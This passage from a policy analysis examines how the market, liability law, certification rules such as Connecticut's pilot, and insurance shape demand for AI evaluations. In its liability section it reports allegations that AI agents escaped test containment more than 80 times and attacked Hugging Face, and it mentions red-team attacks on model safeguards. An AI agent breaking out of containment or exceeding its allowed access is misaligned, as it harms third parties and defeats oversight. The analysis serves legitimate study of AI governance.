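Keeping a test private also lets the evaluator charge for it. Suppose the $3 million test costs $0.2 million per customer to run and is worth $1 million to each. If evaluator and customer split the gain evenly, the price is $0.6 million and the evaluator earns $0.4 million per customer after running costs. With ten customers it earns $4 million, enough to recover the investment, but with five it earns only $2 million. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that sells only to them may never recover its investment.

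The price could also be lower than $0.6 million. Once the evaluator has spent the $3 million, it is better off accepting any price above $0.2 million than losing the sale, and a large developer can use this to push the price down. Economists call this a hold-up problem. An evaluator that expects it will not develop the test unless a customer commits to a price in advance, and a small evaluator may struggle to get that commitment. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend brokering relationships between evaluators and AI companies, which might at least bring in more customers.

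Some customers prefer to run their own evaluations. Wang (2026), in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, calls in-house evaluation a competitive differentiator. Treating evaluation this way may be good business for a company that builds products on AI models, but it gives the company little reason to share its tests.

### Striking results and cheap ones

Evaluators get publicity for frightening results, so they have little reason to measure how often a model misbehaves. Leicht writes that a model misbehaving 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one misbehaving 50% of the time.

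Careful measurement also costs much more than showing that a behavior is possible. One successful attempt shows that a model can deceive its testers. If it does so about 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 9,500 independent trials to estimate the rate to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. But the rate matters a great deal to a company that plans to run the model a million times a day.

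Customers who only need to show that someone tested the model instead want the cheapest test that meets that need. Because evaluation is a credence good, an evaluator that spends more on a better method may be unable to convince them that it is worth a higher price. Leicht thinks that ordinary commercial demand can support tests for a narrow range of risks, but that broader safety evaluation needs political support, such as grants and government contracts.

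### Who pays for new methods

Donors have promised large sums for AI in the public interest. Current AI, launched at a Paris summit in 2025, started with $400 million and aims to reach $2.5 billion within five years. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, has promised $500 million, also over five years. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that such commitments pay for awareness of the problem rather than for checking the systems. METR's $71 million in commitments does pay for checking, but it has to cover individual evaluations as well as new methods.

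There is better evidence of governments' priorities than of how much they spend. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* cites an analysis of two decades of European Union research funding, in which less than a third of AI-related calls for proposals mentioned trustworthiness, privacy, ethics or responsibility. The share that funded new ways of testing AI was probably smaller, since a call can mention trustworthiness without paying for tests.

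Short grants also don't suit tests that need constant renewal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) finds that project funding in Africa has produced high-quality individual evaluations, such as those by Sunbird and Lelapa, but not the permanent teams and computing power needed to keep testing models as they change. Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but public records show no dedicated computing power.

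Commercial funding is growing fastest. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, had annualised revenue of $30 million in January 2026. By June, its annualised revenue from paid evaluations had reached $100 million (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In October, it raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Alice, which attacks models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere to find their weaknesses, raised $140 million (Dina, 2026, *Schwartz*).

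Companies that use AI are also paying for evaluations, which eases the shortage of customers. Vals AI, which keeps its test questions private, says some of the largest corporate users of AI rely on its results to choose models. It raised $40 million in August and said its revenue had grown to eight times the total for 2025. Coval, which tests companies' voice agents before they speak to real callers, raised $28 million (Dina, 2026, *Coval raises $28M to stress-test AI voice agents*).

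These sums were invested in whole companies, and only part of the money will go into better methods. Much of the demand is for tests of how useful or reliable a product is, because customers benefit from those directly. Arena and Vals AI have also started to measure risks, Arena with an index of how far AI departs from human values and Vals AI with a benchmark for cyber risk. But a company choosing a model for its call centre gains little from knowing whether it could help someone attack a power grid, so donors and governments will probably have to keep paying for such tests.

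## How liability law encourages or discourages evaluation

A developer would have more reason to find out whether its model could help someone attack a power grid if it had to pay for the damage, and liability law determines when it must. In a negligence case, the victim must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Product liability is often stricter, because a maker can owe damages for injuries caused by a dangerous defect no matter how careful it was.

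A victim can try to prove a defect in several ways. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design, and that the company failed to warn users. These product liability claims succeed only if the court accepts that a chatbot is a product.

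Under negligence, good testing is evidence of care, and skipping a test that a careful developer would have run can itself be a failure of care. Under strict product liability, good testing is no defence if the product still turns out to be dangerous, so it helps the developer only by preventing harm.

### Two opposite effects on testing

Liability raises s, the share of the harm that the developer bears. If a new law raised s from 0.1 to 0.3 in the running example, the thorough test would save the developer $15 million on average instead of $5 million. The test would still cost $8 million, so the developer would now agree to it.

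But liability can also raise A, the cost of an adverse finding. Before a trial, each side usually has to hand over relevant documents, and a victim's lawyers can use a test report to show that the developer knew about a flaw. That can turn a case about a mistake into one about recklessness, and the court may then add punitive damages to compensation. With s at 0.3, the test stops paying for itself once A exceeds $160 million.

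A depends largely on whether the developer fixes the flaws it finds. If it fixes a flaw before release, the flaw hurts no one and there is nothing to sue over. The report is most damaging if the developer releases the model without fixing the flaw, if the fix doesn't work, or if the flaw has already hurt people.

Suppose proof that the developer knew about a flaw adds $500 million to the damages, and let u be the chance that the developer fails to fix a flaw it has found. On average, each discovery then saves the developer $300 million × (1 − u) and costs it $20 million + $500 million × u. The test costs $7 million in fees and delay and has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, so each discovery must save at least $140 million more than it costs for the developer to break even. The test therefore saves money only if u is below 17.5%. A developer that will release on a fixed date regardless of the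 results may be better off not testing.

Courts can make ignorance less attractive by asking what the developer should have known. Suppose a developer must pay for 30% of any harm if it skips an obvious test, but only 10% if it tests carefully and misses the flaw. If there is a 10% chance of $1 billion in harm without the test, a developer that skips it expects to pay $30 million. Testing reduces that to $5 million, because half of the flaws remain and the developer pays for a tenth of the harm they cause. The $25 million saving is about three times the cost of the test.

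Liability law encourages evaluation only if a court can tell which tests a careful developer would have run. Accounting and engineering have long-established standards for what careful work requires, but frontier AI does not, so a developer can argue that nobody knew the right test at the time.

Liability is also weaker for the largest harms. A developer that can raise $100 billion can pay at most a fifth of a $500 billion loss, even if it is liable for the full amount. And the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used.

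### Evaluation records in the lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, cites evaluation records throughout its complaint to argue both that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was dangerous and that the company tested too little.

To show that OpenAI knew of the risk, Florida quotes the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that "the model may generate undesirable content such as giving advice on committing crimes". OpenAI had published that warning voluntarily three years earlier.

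To show carelessness, Florida alleges that OpenAI brought forward the release of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation. It says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It also says OpenAI's published safety framework required extensive evaluation and third-party auditors for high-risk systems. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a private suit, makes a similar allegation.

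Florida also relies on tests by outsiders. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. A psychiatrist at Boston University tested several chatbots, including ChatGPT. In 90% of cases, the chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in a bedroom for a month without human contact. A developer can't keep this kind of evidence out of court by declining to commission a test.

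The complaint shows that evaluation records can matter in court. It does not cite a report by an evaluator under contract with OpenAI, so it does not show how a judge or jury would treat a report like METR's. Florida also still has to prove its allegations.

Florida is seeking civil penalties from OpenAI of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, so ten thousand violations could cost $100 million. A violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI therefore cannot escape a penalty just by showing that it never looked for problems. Such penalties give the developer more reason to prevent harm, as a higher s does, even though the money doesn't go to victims.

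Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, also under consumer protection laws (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). Similar claims had won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young users lead the industry.

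Authorities may still obtain evaluation results that a company keeps private. In June, a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI (eWeek, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The investigators asked about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and internal tests for it would be an obvious thing to request.

California's November case is different because the state objects to the testing itself. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident.

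California's case against OpenAI gives developers a stronger reason to contain their tests properly than to keep fewer records of them. The state blames OpenAI in part for poor monitoring and for missing signs that agents had escaped, so a developer that recorded less might look more careless.

Liability could also make some tests rarer. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 others asked OpenAI to stop all tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. The request is reasonable from the point of view of the people whose systems were at risk, but if such a pause lasted too long, the company might release a model without knowing what it could do.

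### Four ways to treat a certificate

Legislators who want more testing can offer legal protection to developers whose models are certified by an outside body as meeting a safety standard. If a certified model later hurts someone, the law could ignore the certificate, let a jury consider it as evidence of care, presume that the developer was careful unless the victim proves otherwise, or block the claim with a liability shield.

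The table compares these rules using invented numbers. A developer without a certificate pays for 30% of any harm. A developer can get the same certificate with either the thorough test or the quick check from the earlier example. The thorough test costs $8 million on average and finds half of serious flaws, while the quick check costs $1.9 million and finds a fifth.

| Rule | Share of harm borne after certification | Developer's net gain from thorough test | Developer's net gain from quick check |
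|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 30% | $7 million | $4.1 million |
| Evidence of care | 20% | $12 million | $12.1 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | 10% | $17 million | $20.1 million |
| Liability shield | 0% | $22 million | $28.1 million |

The more protection a certificate gives in court, the more the developer gains from having one, but the less the developer cares about flaws the test misses. Under full liability the developer prefers the thorough test, which averts $50 million of harm on average, but under a presumption or a shield it prefers the quick check, which averts only $20 million.

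Supporters of legal credit say it increases participation. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, says that help in private lawsuits gives AI companies a meaningful incentive to volunteer. The argument is strongest when ordinary liability is low. With s at its original value of 0.1, the developer turned down the thorough test and expected to pay $10 million in damages if it did nothing. If it could earn a liability shield only by taking the thorough test, it would spend $8 million to avoid that $10 million, so it would accept.

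California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have offered certified developers a shield from liability. The usual objection to such shields is that developers will look for the least demanding certificate that protects them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns against letting developers choose and pay their certifiers, and prefers mandatory insurance. The objection is persuasive if a weak certificate protects a developer in court as well as a strong one, because the legal benefit then adds to the pressure to shop for a lenient evaluator.

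A law could instead make the benefit depend on how good the test was. According to BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, Connecticut and California do something like this in hiring discrimination cases, where the quality, recency and results of anti-bias testing are all relevant evidence. An old or superficial test should then help an employer less, and a bad result can count against the employer. But a jury has to judge the quality of the test, which is a credence good. Expert witnesses for each side can help, but they make the case longer and more expensive.

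### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut chose to treat certification as evidence. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot that runs from October 1, 2027, to March 31, 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI models against a standard. Developers do not have to take part.

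Each IVO must tell the state which harms it intends to prevent, what level of risk it considers acceptable, and how it will measure success. It must also explain how it will avoid conflicts of interest, and reassess a model after any material change, such as new training data or a new use. The law does not stop a developer from choosing and paying its own IVO.

Suppose an IVO is approved to check whether chatbots encourage teenagers to harm themselves, and it verifies a company's tutoring chatbot. Later, a family sues because the chatbot encouraged their child to self-harm. The law creates no presumption in the company's favour. The company can show the jury its verification as evidence, and the family can argue that the test was poor or that the company was careless anyway.

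The verification would not help the company if the family sued over bad medical advice, because that is outside the IVO's approved scope. It would not help in a privacy case either. An IVO may check for privacy harms, but a company can use its verification only against private claims for personal injury or property damage. The verification has no effect on enforcement actions by state agencies or the attorney general.

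The company also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important, or failed to make a correction the IVO required. This last condition gives the company a reason to fix the problems the IVO finds. The IVO also risks losing its state approval if a verified model causes the harm that verification was supposed to prevent and the case reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods.

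A law like this would not have helped OpenAI against the states suing it. It might help in the dozens of private injury cases OpenAI faces. But it reduces only what a developer pays after a test has missed something, and it does not protect the test reports. A victim's lawyers could still try to obtain the reports and use an unfixed finding to show that the company knew about the problem, so A may stay as high as before.

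The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then it should know how many developers have signed up and how strict the IVOs' standards are. Injury cases often take years, so the state may not yet know how much a verification influences juries.

### The evaluator's own legal risk

Evaluators can also face lawsuits. A developer might sue an evaluator for revealing confidential information or publishing findings in breach of a contract. People harmed by a model might sue an evaluator that had called it safe.

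A victim usually has no contract with the evaluator, so they have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care. Courts have been wary of such claims when the loss is purely financial. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold an accounting firm liable for mere carelessness to a lender that had relied on its work. Courts may be more open to claims for physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher that had endorsed them with its Good Housekeeping seal.

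An evaluator's fee may not cover its liability risk. Suppose an evaluator charges $600,000 for a test, of which $60,000 is profit, and there is a 5% chance that the model has a serious flaw that the test misses. If one in 50 of those misses leads to the evaluator paying a tenth of a $1 billion harm, its expected loss is $100,000, which is more than its profit. A careful firm would refuse the work, charge more, or ask the developer to cover its losses.

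Suppose an evaluation carries a 0.1% chance of a $100 million liability, which is an expected loss of $100,000. A small non-profit with $10 million might still accept the work, because it cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $10,000. A large firm such as Accenture could pay the whole claim, so it would have to consider the full $100,000. Evaluator liability can therefore drive away the firms that could compensate victims, while doing little to make small evaluators more careful.

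Removing evaluators' liability completely would be a mistake, because the risk of a lawsuit is one of the few things that discourage them from writing lenient reports. One compromise is to limit damages for honest mistakes but not for dishonesty or gross negligence.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

Researchers without a contract face a more immediate danger from the developer. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading developers' policies, none of which fully protected outside researchers. The companies' terms of service banned much safety testing, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Researchers who did such testing risked losing their accounts or facing legal action.

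At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protections covered security testing but needed to explicitly include risks such as bias and harmful outputs. A researcher testing whether users' data can be stolen could therefore have more legal protection than one testing whether a chatbot encourages suicide.

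A safe harbour would protect people who test in good faith. A developer can create one by promising not to sue or ban testers, and a legislature can create one by law. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection. People who test traditional software already have a version of it, through company promises, accepted ways of reporting flaws, and safeguards from the US Department of Justice.

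In the original example, a developer should welcome these testers because it pays them nothing, they don't delay its release, and each flaw they find saves it more than the bad press costs. But this assumes the developer can fix the flaw and can tell a researcher from a criminal posing as one. Stanford HAI adds that companies fear exposing flaws in their products, which makes sense for a developer with a low s.

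Safe harbours for researchers also weaken developers' incentive not to look for flaws. If a researcher reports a flaw to the developer before publishing it, the developer has a dated record of the warning. Ignoring the flaw then becomes riskier, and the developer can no longer avoid learning about it by declining to commission a test.

A company's promise not to sue good-faith testers doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, and the company can withdraw it or decide that a critic did not act in good faith. A statute would be more reliable. Neither should excuse a tester whose agents break into a stranger's website, so both should require testers to contain their experiments and avoid using other people's data.

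### Keeping someone liable

Legal protections that each seem reasonable can together leave victims with little or no compensation. Suppose a certified model causes $1 billion of harm and its developer is fully shielded from liability. A court holds the evaluator liable for careless testing, but the evaluator's contract caps its liability at its $600,000 fee. Victims would then recover less than 0.1% of their losses from the evaluator. The deployer might also owe them damages, but it can argue that it reasonably relied on the certificate.

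Connecticut avoids most of this problem because the developer stays liable and the certificate is only evidence. A state that wanted to offer developers more protection could give a presumption for the specific harms that the evaluator tested, and withdraw it if the developer hid information or left a known flaw unfixed. A state that preferred a liability shield would need another source of compensation, such as compulsory insurance.

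Legislators could also reduce A without reducing s by exempting a developer from punitive damages over a flaw if it had promptly reported the test result to a regulator and seriously tried to fix the flaw. The developer would still have to compensate victims in full. Without the extra $500 million for proof of knowledge, the test in the earlier example would pay as long as the developer expected to leave unfixed fewer than about 47% of the flaws it found, instead of 17.5%. A developer that found a flaw and released the model without trying to fix it would still face the full penalty.

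## Insurance as a source of demand for evaluation

When a developer seeks insurance against damages it might owe, the insurer has its own reason to want the model tested. Before it sells a policy, the insurer has to estimate how likely a claim is and how large it might be. It can pay an evaluator to test the model or require the developer to arrange a test. The result helps it decide whether to offer cover, what premium to charge and what conditions to attach. The insurer can lose money for as long as the policy runs, so it may also monitor the developer and require it to fix new problems.

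Insurance-driven demand for evaluation depends on liability, because a developer that never had to pay for harm would have little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's advisers in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability.

### Why an insurer may want an accurate test

Suppose the developer in the running example is liable for 30% of any harm. Without a test, it can expect to pay $30 million in damages. The thorough test cuts that to $15 million and the quick check to $24 million. A break-even insurer would charge a premium equal to the expected damages, so the developer gains more from the thorough test, as it would if it paid the damages itself.

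Now suppose the insurer charges $15 million after any test. The developer will choose the quick check, and the insurer will lose $9 million on average, because it can expect $24 million in claims. An evaluator paid by the developer can profit from leniency, whereas an insurer bears the losses from its own mistakes. The insurer also can't exaggerate the risk for long, because the developer could find a cheaper insurer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI, makes this argument in AI Frontiers.

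A developer might still avoid testing because a bad result could raise its premium. But Weil expects insurers to charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, which would give developers a reason to grant evaluators access.

Insurance can also make a developer less careful, a problem called moral hazard. If the premium were $30 million whatever the developer did, testing would not lower it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists ways for insurers to counter this, such as setting deductibles, matching premiums to risk, monitoring customers, and refusing to pay after gross negligence. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but says the company did not fund the research.

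### What a coverage cap does

Insurers cap their payouts, so they gain less than society does from preventing accidents whose losses exceed the cap. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an AI accident that costs $50 billion. The expected loss to society is $50 million a year, but an insurer whose policy has a $1 billion cap expects to pay only $1 million. If an evaluation led to fixes that halved the chance, society's expected loss would fall by $25 million a year and the insurer's by $0.5 million. A level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, so the insurer would not buy one for this reason alone.

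Actual caps are much lower. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank paper that Fathom sponsored, says specialised AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. The paper also describes a proposed industry-wide pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. The table applies these limits to the same $50 billion accident.

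| Limit on payment | Insurer's expected payout per year | Share of society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million (largest specialised policies) | $0.05 million | 0.1% |
| $300 million (OpenAI's reported cover) | $0.3 million | 0.6% |
| $1 billion (invented) | $1 million | 2% |
| $20 billion (possible industry pool) | $20 million | 40% |

The developer owes whatever the policy doesn't pay, but it can pay only until its money runs out. After that, a larger disaster costs neither the developer nor the insurer anything more. Weil accepts that, for the most extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

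Weil replies that many precautions reduce both small and large losses. Suppose better containment of AI agents would halve the chance of the $50 billion accident and also halve a 5% chance of a $100 million one. The insurer with the $1 billion cap would save $3 million a year, enough to pay for the audit. Weil points out that the break-in at Hugging Face involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, which could also lead to much worse accidents. His argument is weaker for a danger such as help with biological weapons, where the insurer may see no small losses before a very large one.

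### One model, thousands of claims

An insurer can normally rely on its customers' losses happening at different times. Suppose it covers 1,000 businesses for up to $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. But if all the businesses use the same AI model and one fault would affect them all, there is a 1% chance of $1 billion in claims. The expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer needs far more in reserve. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon calls this "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

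A shared model also makes a good test more valuable to the insurer. Halving the chance of the fault would save the insurer $5 million a year but each business only $5,000, so the insurer would pay for a $1 million test but no single business would. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, compares this to an insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood against fire and benefits when one fireproof house protects the next. If ten insurers each covered a tenth of the businesses, each would save only $0.5 million, so they would have to share the cost of the test. American car insurers share the cost of crash tests by funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

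But the insurers of those 1,000 businesses have no contract with the developer and may not get access to its model. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that insurers could not evaluate frontier models because of restricted releases and saturated benchmarks, so they had to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

Insurers also have little data on past losses. In 2025, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market about AI and found that most answers were based on opinion. Losses have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars over an Air Canada chatbot to $1.5 billion in Anthropic's copyright settlement.

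Evaluation can fill part of this gap. Trout notes that testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear power plant. A test can show how often an attack succeeds, but an insurer also needs to know how many people will try it and how much damage they will do. CSIS therefore recommends an anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on the system that lets American pilots report near misses in return for some protection from penalties.

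### Insurers that compete on leniency

Insurers have had a similar opportunity in cybersecurity for more than two decades. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, conclude that insurers largely failed to make their customers safer. Many relied on questionnaires to assess security because a more accurate assessment might have driven customers to a competitor. Insurers based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often got no discount. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

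A lenient insurer can look successful for years. In the running example, the insurer that accepted the quick check lost $9 million per policy on average, but each policy had a 92% chance of producing no claim. If the outcomes were independent, it would have about a two-in-three chance of selling five such policies without a claim. By then, stricter insurers might have lost their customers.

Insurers can also find it cheaper to reduce liability than to reduce harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers kept investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, in case the findings could be used as evidence of negligence. Trout agrees that this happened and wants disclosure rules and clearer liability to prevent it. He also says cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, such as two-factor authentication.

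### What insurers exclude and what they cover

An insurer that excludes AI from a policy does not need to evaluate the AI. More than 60 American insurers have asked state regulators for permission to add AI exclusions, and regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April 2026. Most use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office that became available in January. One version excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By September, thousands of general liability policies had such an exclusion (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

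The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because an opponent's lawyer mentioned AI. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

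Many older policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by AIUC with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, found that this "silent" cover may account for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. An insurer that has not priced a risk has probably not asked for a test of it.

Other insurers sell AI cover openly. Munich Re has done so since 2018. It agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the model does worse, so it must measure the model's performance to offer the policy. In November, the insurer Cowbell announced a policy for American businesses that use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Coalition Unveils New Affirmative AI Coverage Endorsements* (2026) reports that the cyber insurer Coalition expanded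 its AI cover in December.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, scholars of insurance law, argued in May that fears about AI being uninsurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and that a market would develop as it had for cyber risk. The recent policies support their view for ordinary business uses. But Kalinich has said that the industry does not yet have enough capacity for frontier developers.

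### AIUC-1

AIUC has gone furthest in tying insurance to evaluation. It combines a technical standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, with audits and insurance. The standard has 51 requirements in six areas, according to ElevenLabs, a voice AI company certified under it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership* says certification involves an annual review and quarterly attacks by testers. ElevenLabs went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and became the first company to get an insurance policy backed by the standard.

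In this case, a company bought an evaluation because it led to insurance. But AIUC-1 certifies a particular system or product, so the arrangement creates demand for tests of systems such as customer-service agents. AIUC-1 does not require anyone to examine how a frontier developer runs its business.

AIUC both writes the standard and sells the insurance. How much it gains from strict testing depends on how much of each loss it bears itself rather than passing on to other insurers. A company that earned most of its money from certificates and commissions would have incentives closer to those of an evaluator paid by its clients.

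AIUC is also a donor to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier developers but does not carry them out. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI and led the proposal for AI Assurance Levels, told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that AIUC sees audits as a way to check compliance with its standards. This plausibly explains the donation, and it means AIUC could benefit commercially if AVERI succeeds. Fathom, which wants governments to license verifiers, is also a donor to AVERI.

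### The case for mandatory insurance

Developers have little reason to buy insurance for losses so large that they could not pay them anyway. Weil therefore wants governments to require it. The government would set minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, while insurers would assess the models using their own specialists or outside evaluators. This would raise s for harms that would otherwise bankrupt a developer. Weil offers the plan as an alternative to licensed verifiers that developers choose and pay.

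Supporters of such verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to test electrical products. Weil replies that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers can pay for its tests today, he argues, because an appliance's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they want a strict test. But the victims of an AI cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer.

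Under Weil's plan, each policy would cover the developer's whole operation for a year. A new frontier training run or a public release of model weights would trigger a fresh assessment. Insurers would have to disclose their assessments and would be liable for false ones.

Weil answers the objection that nobody can price the risk by noting that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses, and that they can charge more where evidence is thin. This would make cover available, but it would not necessarily create demand for evaluation. If an insurer charges careful and careless developers the same high premium, neither gains from a better test. Trout points out that even a crude premium would discourage risky activity if it rose with the scale of a developer's business.

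A developer could try to meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this option. The parent would be judging its own risk again, so Trout would ban pure captives. He would also limit the requirement to catastrophic risks, because he argues that ordinary market pressure already does more to prevent smaller accidents. Weil would start with the losses that private insurers can afford to pay.

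Several proposals would extend cover beyond what one insurer can pay:

- Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, recommends a mutual, an insurer that the frontier developers would own together. Each would have money at stake in the others' safety. But they might also agree to go easy on one another, and they would have to trust a body run partly by rivals with their secrets.
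- Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three layers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool, and government cover for the largest losses. According to CSIS, the AIUC-led report on AI agents warns that the American government's support for terrorism insurance works in practice as a subsidy, and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard. CSIS itself prefers to put industry money at risk first.
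- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors would earn interest in normal years and lose money after a disaster. They too would have a reason to want accurate evaluations.

### Whether insurers have reduced risk before

Trout's best historical example may be workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American laws made employers clearly liable for injuries at work, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Car insurers paid for crash ratings and campaigned for airbags, and deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century. But technology, government rules and medical care also changed in these periods, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from insurance.

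Nuclear power provides better evidence that insurers can estimate rare risks. In the 1970s, insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor operated. A government report had put it at one in 20,000. According to Trout, the insurers' figure was roughly right. That is a success for pricing, but it does not show that insurers made reactors safer than government inspectors alone would have.

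Nuclear insurers could also check their estimate fairly soon. At one incident per 400 reactor-years, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one incident about every four years. An insurer that covered AI developers against a disaster with a 0.1% chance per year could wait centuries to find out whether it had charged the right price.

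## What deployers and public buyers demand before they purchase

A customer can put pressure on a developer more simply than an insurer can, by refusing to buy a model until someone has tested it. Miles Brundage told Kahn that big businesses may come to demand audits. For now, they mostly have to trust what developers say about their own tests.

A deployer may have to pay when a model goes wrong, as Air Canada did over its chatbot, but it cannot see how the developer trained the model or what the developer's staff worry about. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, consider the resulting uncertainty a major barrier to the use of AI in business. They model the value of an AI project to a company as E − λσ, where E is the expected return, σ is its standard deviation, and λ measures how much the company dislikes uncertainty.

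Suppose a hospital expects to save $2 million, with a standard deviation of $5 million, by having a model draft discharge instructions. If λ is 0.5, the project is worth −$0.5 million to the hospital, and it won't buy. A credible evaluation that cut the standard deviation to $3 million would raise the value to $0.5 million without changing the model. The developer would gain a customer, and the profit on that sale is part of R.

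The hospital would pay at most $500,000 for such an evaluation, and a basic audit of a developer costs $300,000 to $600,000. Even if the audit cost $300,000, the developer would not have to admit an auditor sent by one hospital, and every other hospital considering the same model would benefit without paying.

### When a deployer pays for its own test

Testing one use is a better investment. The hospital could give the model a few hundred old cases and have its doctors grade the drafts. If there is a 5% chance of a systematic error that would cost the hospital $5 million, and a $100,000 test has a 50% chance of finding it, the test prevents an average of $125,000 in losses. The test requires only ordinary access to the model, and a rival with different patients and software would learn little from the results. But it would not show whether the same model can help someone write malware, and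 the hospital would bear almost none of that harm.

An indemnity, a contractual promise to cover a customer's losses, can make even this test unattractive to the hospital. If the developer agreed to reimburse 80% of the hospital's losses, the test would save the hospital only $25,000. According to Moreira Tomei and colleagues, AI providers have resorted to offering unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. An indemnity moves the motive to test from the deployer to the developer, which has better access to the model, and raises s in the developer's calculation. However, it doesn't help people who have no contract, and many indemnities in AI contracts cover only copyright claims.

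### What certificates show

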